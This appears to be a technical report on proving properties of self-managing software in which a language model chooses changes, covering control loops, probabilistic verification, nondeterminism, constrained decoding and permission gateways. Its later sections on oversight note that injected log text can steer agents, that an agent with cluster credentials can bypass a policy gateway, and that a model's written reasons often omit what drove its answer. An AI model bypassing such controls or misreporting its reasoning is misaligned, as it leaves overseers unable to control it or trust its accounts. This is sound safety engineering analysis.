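# Formal guarantees for self-managing software whose decisions are made by a large language model

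## Self-managing software and the decisions a language model takes in it

Self-managing software, also called self-adaptive or autonomic software, monitors its own operation and changes its own configuration to keep meeting its goals. For example, it might restart a process that hangs, add servers when traffic rises, or return to the previous version when a new one malfunctions. Engineers have long written the rules for such changes by hand, or had a program compute the best change from a mathematical description of the system, and they developed methods for proving that the changes do no harm. In the last few years, they have begun to let large language models (LLMs) choose the changes. LLMs are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text in response to a prompt. An LLM can use information that the rules don't cover, such as an unfamiliar log message or release note,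 but it can also propose an action that no rule would have allowed, which raises the question of what engineers can still prove about the software.

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a self-managing system into two parts. The managed system serves the users, and the managing system is a feedback loop that observes the managed system and changes it. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described the standard form of this loop in 2003. The loop monitors the managed system and its surroundings, analyses whether its goals are still being met, plans a change if they are not, and executes the plan. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as past measurements and a map of which service calls which. The loop is called MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

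### A slow checkout

An online shop might run its checkout service on Kubernetes, an open-source platform that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Operators declare a desired state, such as six copies of the checkout service at version 42, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster until the actual state matches. Each copy runs in a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops.

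The shop releases version 42, which contains a cache that never discards anything, so memory fills up. The program pauses more and more often to reclaim memory, which slows its responses. Services waiting for an answer then retry their calls, which adds load. Soon the response time exceeds the shop's service-level objective, its numerical target for how fast checkout should be. This chain of causes follows a payment-service incident that *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses as an illustration.

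The managing system now has four plausible options. It can restart the pods, which empties their memory and brings the response time down until the cache fills again. It can scale by adding pods, which spreads the load over more copies of the same fault. It can roll back to version 41, which removes the cause, but version 41 may fail on orders that version 42 has stored in a new format. Or it can patch the running configuration, for instance by capping the cache size, which keeps the new release but puts an untested setting into production. Even after the right choice, recovery is complete only when the response time and the queues behind the service are back at an acceptable level, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

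A conventional managing system would probably respond by scaling. The autoscaler that comes with Kubernetes does so when a measurement such as processor or memory load crosses a threshold. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this mechanism with management by language models. The threshold rule is simple to analyse, but here it would treat only the symptom. The evidence that would point to a rollback (a release an hour ago, a line about caching in its notes) is text, which the rule cannot use.

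### How a language model produces a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every possible first token of the answer. The surrounding program draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ is therefore a product:

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

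The model's decision can be a plain-text answer such as "roll back checkout to version 41", but more often it is a tool call, a structured request to run a command or an interface function. Two runs on the same prompt can lead to different actions, and one more log line in the prompt can change the probability of every possible answer.

Zhao and colleagues write the decision of such a system at time t as a draw from a distribution, d ~ π(…), which depends on the observations so far, the causes still under consideration, the map of services, stored knowledge, the available tools and the permissions. The draw may be a query, a test, an action, a request for human help or a decision to stop. An action must be one that the system may take without asking a person. The formula states this condition but does not enforce it. Sampling can still produce a forbidden command, so another component has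 to refuse it.

### Adviser, planner or agent

Engineers place the language model in the managing system in three main ways.

A language model acting as an adviser leaves the decision to a conventional planner. Li and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as supplying prior knowledge to a planner that searches through possible changes. In the shop, the language model would suggest starting the search with a rollback, based on the release notes, and the planner would still compute the expected effect of each change and pick one. Human engineers can also take the planner's place. For example, *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes two open-source Kubernetes tools, K8sGPT and HolmesGPT, that explain faults and propose diagnoses.

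When a language model serves as a planner inside a fixed loop, it chooses the action, but ordinary code controls when the model is called, what goes into the prompt and what happens to the answer. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop and tests it on a simulated web application whose capacity the loop can adjust. If the response time passes a critical limit, 750 milliseconds in the paper's example, a small rule-based controller immediately lowers the quality of the pages. In calmer periods, the language model receives the goals and the hard limits, such as a maximum of three servers. It can look up earlier episodes and use a predictive component to estimate the effect of adding a server. Its proposal then goes to a verifier, which accepts or rejects it. The model selects its own queries, so the line between planner and agent is not sharp, but every change must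 go through the verifier.

As an agent, the language model runs the loop itself. It receives a goal and a set of tools, and it decides which tools to call, in what order, and when to stop. In the shop, it might read the memory graphs, compare the two versions, restart one pod as an experiment, and then roll back the rest. It might also roll back first and read the graphs later, because the architecture doesn't prescribe an order.

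Systems that place the language model in the same position can still differ in how much they let it change without a human decision. Zhao and colleagues grade this authority separately, in five levels: scoring data offline, giving advice, read-only investigation, taking actions that a person approves, and a closed loop that carries out only pre-approved, reversible actions. An agent that can only read logs can do less damage than a planner whose every answer is sent straight to the cluster.

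### The planner and the agent compared

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Kara, Mate and colleagues, mainly from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), compares the last two placements most directly. The researchers used small open language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to manage two standard test systems. In DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network, the managing system sets transmission power and routing to try to save energy without losing data packets. In Malware Infection, it cuts and restores links between computers to try to stop an infection while keeping the network dense. The planner version answered two prompts per round, one for analysis and one for planning. The agent version had five tools for reading the status, metrics and history and for making or skipping a change. Ordinary code checked every proposed action against the limits of the managed system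 and dropped the invalid ones. For comparison, the researchers also ran hand-written expert rules, random changes and no changes, each ten times.

No approach did best on both goals of either system. On DeltaIoT, the best agent, which used the language model Qwen 3.5, lost 6.5% of packets, against 11.4% for the expert rules, but used about 12% more energy. On Malware Infection, both agents kept about 90% of the computers healthy, against 81% for the expert rules, but Qwen's network ended up sparser (a density of 0.80 against 0.89). Kara and colleagues conclude that language models are a reasonable stopgap where nobody has written good rules, but should not replace good rules that already exist. The stopgap conclusion needs a qualification, because the planner version's prompts contained sample answers from runs of the expert rules.

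The approaches differ more clearly in running time and token use. The rules needed about two milliseconds per round. Median times ranged from 1 to 9 seconds for the planner version and from 11 to 45 seconds for the agent version, which used up to twice as many tokens. A 45-second delay is acceptable for a slow checkout but not for a fault that spreads within one second.

The rejected actions are the most informative result for anyone who wants guarantees. The expert rules never proposed an invalid action. On DeltaIoT, 5.6% of Qwen's proposals were invalid when it acted as planner and 10.6% when it acted as agent; on Malware Infection, the shares were 43.5% and 90.0%. The agent did worse than the planner in three of the four pairs that used the same language model. The exception was Ministral 3 on DeltaIoT, whose share of invalid proposals was 42.4% as planner and 34.5% as agent. Kara and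 colleagues suspect that an agent's growing record of tool results crowds out the limits stated in the tool descriptions, whereas the planner's prompt starts afresh each round. Most of the proposals that failed on Malware Infection would have left a computer with too few links, so the agents' good health figures depended on the checker to keep the network connected. Larger language models may well break fewer limits, and these results come from only two test systems.

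### What operators run in 2026

Large cloud companies now sell agents for this work and use them on their own services. In March 2026, Microsoft made its Azure SRE Agent generally available (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running) and reported more than 35,000 mitigated incidents and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. A month later, it reported more than 50,000 hours saved in nine months. The two figures agree only if most of the saving fell in the last few of those months. By August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reported use on over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without a human. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can use the agent to automate any operation that the Azure command line offers.

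Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a rival called the AWS DevOps Agent. AWS cites preview users who report up to 75% less time to resolve an incident and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. On another AWS page, the audiobook company Audible reports 84% accuracy.

Such numbers deserve caution, and not only because the sellers have an interest in them. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* observes that reported accuracy for tools of this type usually lacks a controlled comparison with the language model switched off, so readers can't tell whether the agent was capable or the incidents were easy. The academic record has a similar weakness. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed the abstracts of the published studies and found four operations agents with reports of production use. All four reports came from the operators that had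 built the agents. One agent, XiHe, assisted in over 3,000 incidents in twelve months and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. Another, DualLane, had 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year in service.

Independent evidence shows tighter human control over agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents in many fields and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One operations agent in the interviews only wrote bug reports for engineers, and another recommended actions that engineers then carried out. The data are a year old, and permissions have probably loosened since. Still, when Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems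 from the literature, only two had changed anything on their own authority.

None of these figures bounds the harm a wrong action can do. An agent that resolves half of all incidents may still delete the orders database once, and ruling that out requires a different type of statement.

### Traces and what one can require of them

A trace is the recorded sequence of actions, arguments and results in one run. For the slow checkout, the trace might show that the software measured a response time of 2.4 seconds, restarted all pods, and then measured 0.3 seconds. An hour later it measured 2.2 seconds, rolled back to version 41, and measured 0.3 seconds again.

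A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that checkout never has fewer than two running pods. If a run violates it, the violation appears at a definite point in a finite trace. "The response time eventually falls below one second" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it, because the response time could still fall later. With a deadline, as in "the response time falls below one second within ten minutes", it becomes a safety property, since after ten minutes the trace shows either success or a violation. Operators nearly always have a deadline in mind, and it is useful to include it in the written requirement.

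Logicians abbreviate these requirements with the operators G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). G ¬down means that the service is never down. The formula ¬rollback U backup means that no rollback happens before a backup exists and that a backup eventually exists.

### Adding probabilities

Machines fail at random, so it is often impossible to guarantee that something will never happen. The system model, a mathematical description of the managed software and its environment, is then usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by four components: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. A strategy determines which action to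 take at each step. It may depend on everything that has happened so far and may be random, so a language model that picks from the actions in A counts as a strategy.

Here is a toy MDP for the checkout, with invented numbers. It starts in the state "slow", and the states "healthy" and "down" end the incident. Each action leads to one of the three:

| Action in state "slow" | Healthy | Still (or again) slow | Down |
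|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Scale | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Roll back | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Patch | 0.950 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The shop requires P≥0.99[never unavailable], or P≥0.99[G ¬down] in symbols, which means that checkout must stay up throughout a run with probability at least 0.99. This differs from requiring checkout to work 99% of the time, which would permit more than 14 minutes of outage every day. The requirement also doesn't cover a year of incidents. If each of 100 independent incidents has exactly a 99% chance of passing without an outage, the chance of at least one outage among them is about 63%.

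An immediate rollback satisfies the requirement, with probability 0.995. Scaling once and then rolling back gives 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.99003, which is just enough. Scaling twice before the rollback gives about 0.985, which is too low. A single restart before the rollback also fails, and a patch, followed by a rollback if checkout is still slow, reaches only 0.980. A strategy that restarts forever leads to an outage with probability 1, although each restart on its own looks harmless.

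Arya and colleagues call the least favourable of these values the worst case. For a lower bound such as ≥0.99, it is the minimum over all the strategies under consideration. If the worst case meets the threshold, every strategy does, so there is no need to know how the language model chooses. In the toy MDP, the worst case over all strategies is zero, so the shop can guarantee nothing about an arbitrary language model that can use all four actions. The shop can remove actions until the worst case is acceptable (if only rollback remains, the worst case is then 0.995), or it can try to find out how often its particular language model chooses badly.

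### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee here has four parts: a property, the cases it covers, the assumptions it needs, and its strength. The strength may be "always", "with at least this probability", or "with this statistical confidence". Statistical confidence is based on a sample of observed runs and allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

If rollback is the only permitted action, the shop's checkout has a 0.995 probability of never going down while the managing system handles an incident. This guarantee covers every incident that begins in the state "slow", whatever text the language model produces. It assumes that the numbers in the table are right, that the monitoring recognises the state correctly, and that the cluster executes rollbacks and nothing else.

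A guarantee is hard to use if any of its parts is missing. A root-cause accuracy of 94% gives a number for the strength, but not which incidents it covers or what has to hold for the next incident to resemble them. People most easily forget the assumptions, which are especially hard to maintain when a language model makes the decisions. If the shop's agent has a general command line, it can take actions that aren't in the table, so the 0.995 no longer applies to it.

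## How conventional controllers are assured and which assumptions a language model breaks

Engineers were proving properties of self-managing software long before language models could run it. They mainly either checked a model of the system repeatedly during operation or used guarantees from feedback control theory. Later work added procedures for keeping the evidence up to date. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the component that chooses the changes. Ordinary code satisfies these assumptions so easily that they get little attention until a language model replaces it.

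### Checking the system model again during operation

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) starts from the formula S, D ⊨ R, where S describes how the software behaves, D states the assumptions about its environment, and R lists the requirements. The formula means that R follows from S and D. A proof made before release applies to the running software only while D is true, and environments change, so the managing system has to repeat the proof during operation.

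Their example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and then changes a drug, raises an alarm or does nothing. It relies on outside services that sometimes fail. The system model is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without any choice of actions. One requirement says that an analysis may lead to a failed alarm with a probability of at most 0.005. A program can derive a formula for this probability in advance:

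P = (1 − y) · 0.12 · x

Here x is the alarm service's failure rate, y is the analysis service's failure rate, and 0.12 is the share of results that call for an alarm. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, P is about 0.0048, so the requirement holds.

During operation, a monitoring component counts successes and failures and updates x and y by Bayesian learning, which combines the earlier estimate with each new observation. If x rises to 0.042, P rises to 0.00503 and the requirement fails. The system can detect this before any alarm triggered by an analysis has failed, because patients can also request alarms, and failures of those alarms raise x too. The managing system then repeats the calculation for the other available combinations of services and deploys one that passes. Calinescu and colleagues report acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems. Larger systems need faster algorithms,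 such as those that use formulas derived in advance.

The same approach could work for the online shop's table of actions. If 2 in 100 rollbacks left checkout down, instead of the 1 in 200 assumed in the table, a rollback would no longer meet the 0.99 requirement, and the managing system would detect this from its own records.

### Guarantees from control theory

Control engineers express a goal as a setpoint y°, the desired value of a measurement y(t). The error is e(t) = y° − y(t). *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (Cámara, Weyns and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of control properties and translates them into temporal logic. A system is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that an output that starts within δ of the setpoint stays within ε of it forever. In symbols, |y − y°| < δ ⇒ G(|y − y°| < ε). A stable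 system may never reach the setpoint. If its error also shrinks to zero, it is asymptotically stable. The settling time is the earliest time after which the error stays below ε, or infinity if there is none. Engineers also measure overshoot, which is how far the output swings past the setpoint, and steady-state error, which is the error that remains once the output settles. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) uses these two measures to evaluate adaptation.

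Suppose a controller adjusts the checkout's capacity in rounds, and each round multiplies the error in response time by a fixed number λ, so that e(k+1) = λ·e(k). The error shrinks toward zero if and only if |λ| < 1. If checkout starts 1.4 seconds slower than its target and λ = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875 seconds over four rounds. With λ = −0.5, it shrinks just as fast, but the response time first drops 0.7 seconds below the target, and the shop pays for servers it doesn't need. With λ = −1.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the response time never settles.

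*Automated Control of Multiple Software Goals using Multiple Actuators* (Maggio, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2017) extends this kind of argument to several goals and several actuators, the settings that the controller can change. The paper's tool switches the actuators at random between their lowest and highest values, records the effects, fits linear equations to them, checks whether the actuators can reach the goals, and generates the controller. Within the limits of the actuators, each decision is a fixed matrix multiplied by the current state. The eigenvalues of another matrix, which describes the controller and the software together, replace λ. If they all have a magnitude below one, the error goes to zero. If the goals conflict, the controller gets as close to them as it can, according to weights the user sets.

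The method requires knowing the limits of every actuator and measuring what each one does in tests before deployment. The fitted equations are approximate, so a filter corrects the estimated state as new measurements arrive. In *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees* (Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio, 2014), the guarantees likewise rest on a description of the software, and the controller keeps updating that description.

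### Evidence that has to keep up

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) argues that people and the system itself must keep producing assurance evidence for as long as self-adaptive software runs. Four of its ten requirements matter most for language models. The assurance process must keep quantifying the uncertainties that affect it. It must update the assurance argument before the system does anything the previous version did not cover. It also needs evidence for its own tools and human activities, so a model checker that produces evidence at run time needs certification for that use. People must be able to audit the result.

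Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, put much of this into practice with a seven-stage method called ENTRUST. Engineers model the controller and the managed system, verify the controller, and write an assurance case (a structured argument backed by evidence) with gaps for whatever they cannot know yet. They then assemble and deploy the controller. During operation, the controller adapts the managed system and fills the gaps with fresh evidence after each change.

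One of the two test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that satisfy both requirements, the controller must pick the one that minimises a weighted sum that penalises energy use and slow travel. If it finds no configuration that satisfies both requirements within two seconds of a change, the vehicle must stop.

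The engineers describe the controller's four MAPE steps as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Before deployment, the model checker UPPAAL proves that the controller never gets stuck and that the two-second rule always applies. The other requirements depend on how fast the sensors actually work, so they can only be proved during the mission. In one scenario, sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then evaluates 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each), and the controller switches from sensor 3 to sensor 1 and raises the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. Without the change, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres.

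A virtual machine executes the verified automata directly, which avoids the errors that translating them into code could introduce. The guarantee still depends on the virtual machine, UPPAAL and PRISM, none of which has been proved correct. The virtual machine has been tested, and confidence in UPPAAL and PRISM comes from testing and long use. The method also assumes that the managed system and its requirements are correct.

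### Where a language model doesn't fit

These methods work with a decision rule that engineers can write down and reason about, such as "deploy the cheapest configuration that passes", a matrix multiplication, or a rule list (discussed in a later section). A language model's weights and the code that runs it are technically a rule too, since they fix the probability of every answer, but nobody can derive a statement like "this never restarts all pods at once" from billions of weights.

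Neural-network verifiers try to derive such statements by taking a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within certain ranges, and proving that none of them leads to a forbidden output. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey the use of language models in control systems and conclude that classical verification of this kind, with exact verifiers such as Reluplex and Verisig, is computationally infeasible at the scale of an LLM. Reluplex became known in 2017 for proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, whereas even the small language models in the KIT experiments had at least 8 billion parameters. Researchers have certified small transformers (the type of network used in LLMs), but only for narrow tasks such as classifying a sentence as positive or negative when a few of its words change. More computing power would not remove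 the whole difficulty, because a verifier also needs a formal definition of the forbidden outputs, which is much harder to write for a paragraph of advice than for a steering angle.

Conventional controllers also read bounded inputs. The underwater vehicle's controller reads three measurement rates, and an engineer can say in advance which values are plausible. A language model reads logs, release notes and error messages, some of which contain text that customers or attackers wrote. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Restricting the prompt to a few numeric fields would restore the bounds but remove the text that was the reason for using a language model.

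With ENTRUST, engineers can trace a requirement to the running controller. They state the two-second rule in a sentence, translate it into a formula, and prove that the formula holds for the automata that the virtual machine executes. If they put the same sentence into a prompt, they cannot trace it to the model's action in a comparable way. The sentence may make violations rarer, but it does not rule them out, as the agents' many invalid proposals in the KIT experiments showed.

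Ordinary code also stays the same until its owner changes it. Weyns and colleagues noted in 2019 that third-party components are an exception, since they may change without notice to the application's owner. A language model that a company rents over the internet is such a component. The provider can replace the weights, the hidden instructions or the hardware, and any of these changes can alter decisions that the customer has already tested. A company can avoid most of this by running a fixed version of an open language model on its own machines, but it then has to maintain that version itself.

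### Random choices and unknown odds

Probabilistic methods can handle a controller that makes random choices, as long as the probabilities are known. Randomness alone therefore doesn't rule out proofs about a language model, though people often give it as the reason nobody can prove anything about one.

In the checkout example, the probability of avoiding an outage was 0.995 for an immediate rollback and 0.97985 for a patch with a rollback if needed. If a controller chooses the patch with probability q and the rollback otherwise, the overall probability is

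0.995 − 0.01515 · q

This stays at or above 0.99 as long as q is at most about 0.33, so the controller can patch at random in up to about a third of incidents and still meet the requirement.

With a language model, nobody knows q. An engineer can estimate it by running the same prompt many times, but the estimate holds only for that prompt. For example, q might be 0.05 in the tests but 0.9 when a log contains the line "known issue, fixed by cache setting". The worst case over all permitted actions still doesn't depend on q, but any less cautious guarantee requires a sample of incidents that resemble future ones. Such a guarantee relies on statistical bounds, which have their own assumptions.

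### Why the output varies at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

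Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Adding the same numbers in the same order still gives the same result, so rounding alone does not make the output vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation to the way servers process several users' prompts together in batches, whose size depends on traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that different batch sizes make the software split its long sums differently, which changes the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and all later tokens then build on a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism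 in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics processors can have the same effect, especially with language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Above temperature zero, the same errors change the probability of each choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and language models and found that they hardly varied near 0 or 1 but varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. If "restart" and "roll back" each have a probability of about one half, other customers' traffic can therefore affect how often the shop's software rolls back.

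Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of the sums, whatever else is in the batch, and repeated runs of one prompt at temperature zero then gave bit-for-bit identical outputs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later integration cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output can force its whole batch through the slower code, which reduced throughput by 56% in one case. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the loss by controlling the shape of each computation instead of replacing all the code. It achieves 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant computation, with equally repeatable output. For temperatures above zero, the operator must also fix the starting value, or seed, of the random number generator, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats as a separate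 problem from the numerical one.

Repeatability helps assurance because engineers can replay an incident exactly, and a test result for a given prompt stays valid for that prompt. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a language model that wrongly restarts the pods will do so every time, in every cluster that sends the same prompt. Real incidents also hardly ever repeat a prompt exactly, because timestamps and measurements differ, so engineers still can't infer the next decision from the tested ones.

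### Are the stated reasons evidence?

Agents usually explain what they do. After a rollback, for example, the record might contain the sentence "version 42 introduced a cache that never discards entries". If such explanations reliably matched the actual cause of the decision, they could replace some of the missing traceability and help meet the requirement that people can audit the evidence.

However, a language model produces its explanation by the same token-by-token process as its action, and nothing forces the two to agree. In a planner that works by logical rules, the printed derivation is the computation that led to the plan. Li and colleagues caution that language models produce text that simulates human reasoning, which doesn't mean that they reason as symbolic programs do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its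 answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer language models may do better, but an auditor would need to know how much better they do on operations work rather than quiz questions.

An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. An engineer can look up whether version 42 has such a cache, and if it does, the rollback was probably sensible, whatever led the language model to choose it. The explanation alone does not show that the model would decide the same way in a similar case.

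### The comparison with human operators

It may seem unfair to demand guarantees from a language model when companies let engineers run production systems without proof that they won't type the wrong command when tired. Weyns and colleagues call human behaviour intrinsically uncertain and count it among the standard sources of uncertainty.

The objection is a sound argument against banning language models until they are proved correct, but a weaker one for giving them a human operator's freedom. Companies supplement an operator's judgement by restricting permissions, having colleagues review risky changes, and drawing on decades of experience with human error. Regulators take a similar approach to automation. Calinescu and colleagues mention British aviation rules that allow certain self-adapting functions in drones of up to 20 kilograms, provided the drone stays within its operator's sight.

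Language models also fail differently from engineers. Ten engineers would probably not all misread a strange log line in the same way, but ten copies of one language model might, and they could act on the misreading in ten clusters within a minute. The comparison with engineers is therefore a reason to limit both, and the limits on the language model have to take effect as quickly as it acts.

### Keeping the language model in the outer loop

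Du and Chan propose controlling a system with two loops. A fast inner controller with proven stability controls the system directly. In a slow outer loop, a language model chooses the inner controller's parameters θ, such as targets or limits, every few seconds or minutes. The inner controller keeps using these values until new ones arrive, even if a call to the language model fails. Control theory already has tools for such delays and lost messages.

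Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Du and Chan write the language model's choice as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error, and they assume a known limit on how often large errors occur:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

If the inner controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its parameters, a parameter error of size ‖δ‖ disturbs the output by at most L·‖δ‖. An inner controller that tolerates bounded disturbances would then keep the system near its target. The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", since in general nobody can supply β. A language model's answers can look as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so its own probabilities do not reveal the error rate. The survey found almost no stability analyses of systems with a language model in the loop, in any of the fields it covers.

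Du and Chan find that guarantees get weaker as the language model moves closer to the machinery. LLM4PLC uses a language model to write code for industrial controllers, and classical tools can verify this code before it runs. In SayCan, a language model suggests steps to a robot, and a separate component filters out those the robot can't carry out. RT-2 turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, with essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan conclude that the language model belongs in the outer loop for now because of what can currently be proved. They think that faster language models, certified filters and a bound on the error could eventually change this.

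For managing software, the advice works well where the language model sets a number. If the model chooses an autoscaler's response-time target and ordinary code keeps the value between 0.5 and 1 second, the error can never exceed half a second, whatever the model writes. Frequent changes would still need attention, because switching between individually stable settings can make a system unstable, and the survey describes this problem as largely unanalysed for language models. Many operations decisions, however, are choices between distinct actions, such as restarting a database or deleting it. These choices have no distance δ to bound, so a guarantee has to come from controlling which actions the model can choose.

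## Restricting the actions the language model can choose

As the checkout example showed, engineers don't need to know how a language model chooses if every action it is permitted to choose is acceptable. A guarantee based on this restriction needs no assumptions about the language model, so it still holds if the provider replaces the weights, an attacker hides instructions in a log, or the language model's answers are random. Engineers only have to trust the system model and the component that enforces the restriction, which must be outside the language model.

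Restricting the available actions reduces the language model's freedom to choose. A restriction that leaves only one action gives a perfect guarantee but makes the model pointless. The mechanisms below are ordered from the weakest, which controls only the form of an answer, to the strongest, which takes the current state into account.

### Masking tokens that break the format

Because a language model writes one token at a time, a program can intervene before each draw. In constrained decoding, engineers write a grammar, for instance for a tool call in JSON (a standard text format for structured data) with the fields "action" and "replicas", where a replica is one running copy of the service. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a complete call and masks the others by setting their probability to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add up to one.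 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in this report's notation is:

p_C(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Zₜ is the total probability the language model assigns to the allowed tokens. If it assigns 0.5 to "restart", 0.2 to "rollback" and 0.3 to "delete", and the grammar doesn't allow "delete", then Zₜ is 0.7. Dividing by Zₜ raises the probability of "restart" to about 0.71 and "rollback" to about 0.29.

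Every finished answer then fits the grammar, but the numbers in it can be absurd. The grammar allows a request for 500 replicas as well as a request for 5. Engineers can write a maximum of 10 into the grammar, but a fixed grammar doesn't adjust to the current load. A fixed grammar would also have allowed most of the invalid proposals on Malware Infection in the KIT experiments, because whether a computer ends up with too few links depends on the links it already has.

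Engineers have worried that masking also makes the answers worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer, provided that this answer fits the grammar and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Masking then divides that probability by Z₁·Z₂·…·Zₙ, and no Z is above 1. The researchers also tested eleven open language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons between different prompts and formats. In one test, the models had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning, masking the final answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for all six models compared.

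*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters on turning 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every answer had the right format whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct answers from 91.5% to 48%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a meeting that should have lasted 30.

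This result need not contradict the proof, which treats the correct answer as one exact string of tokens. A language model may be more likely to write the same calendar entry with different spacing or field order. If the grammar forbids that version, masking forces the model to produce text it would rarely write, which may have happened here. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final object. When ordinary code repackaged the freely written calendar entries, accuracy stayed at 91.5%.

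A managing system would therefore investigate in plain text and apply the grammar only to the tool call at the end. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, because a program that checks only the format would accept any well-formed answer. In Ray's larger test, with three language models of under 2 billion parameters, enforcing the format raised the share of well-formed but wrong answers from 49.5% to 88.9%.

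### Default-deny permissions

A list of forbidden commands is hard to complete. If the shop forbids its agent to delete the checkout service, the agent can still scale the service to zero replicas, which also makes checkout unavailable to customers. Default-deny permissions avoid this problem by refusing any action that is not explicitly allowed. They support least privilege, an older security principle that gives each component only the permissions its task requires.

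AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial version. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and checks it against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. The gateway blocks every call unless a policy allows it. AWS explains that this approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

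AWS gives the example of a customer-service agent that tries to refund 450 on an order. The gateway turns the call into an authorization request that lists the user, the tool, the gateway and the arguments. The policy allows refunds below 500, so the call goes through. The gateway would refuse a refund of 550, whatever reasons the language model gave. A similar rule could cap the checkout at 10 replicas.

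This rule applies to each call separately, so two refunds of 450 would both pass. It also applies only to calls that go through the gateway. If the agent has a command line and a password for the cluster, it can bypass the gateway.

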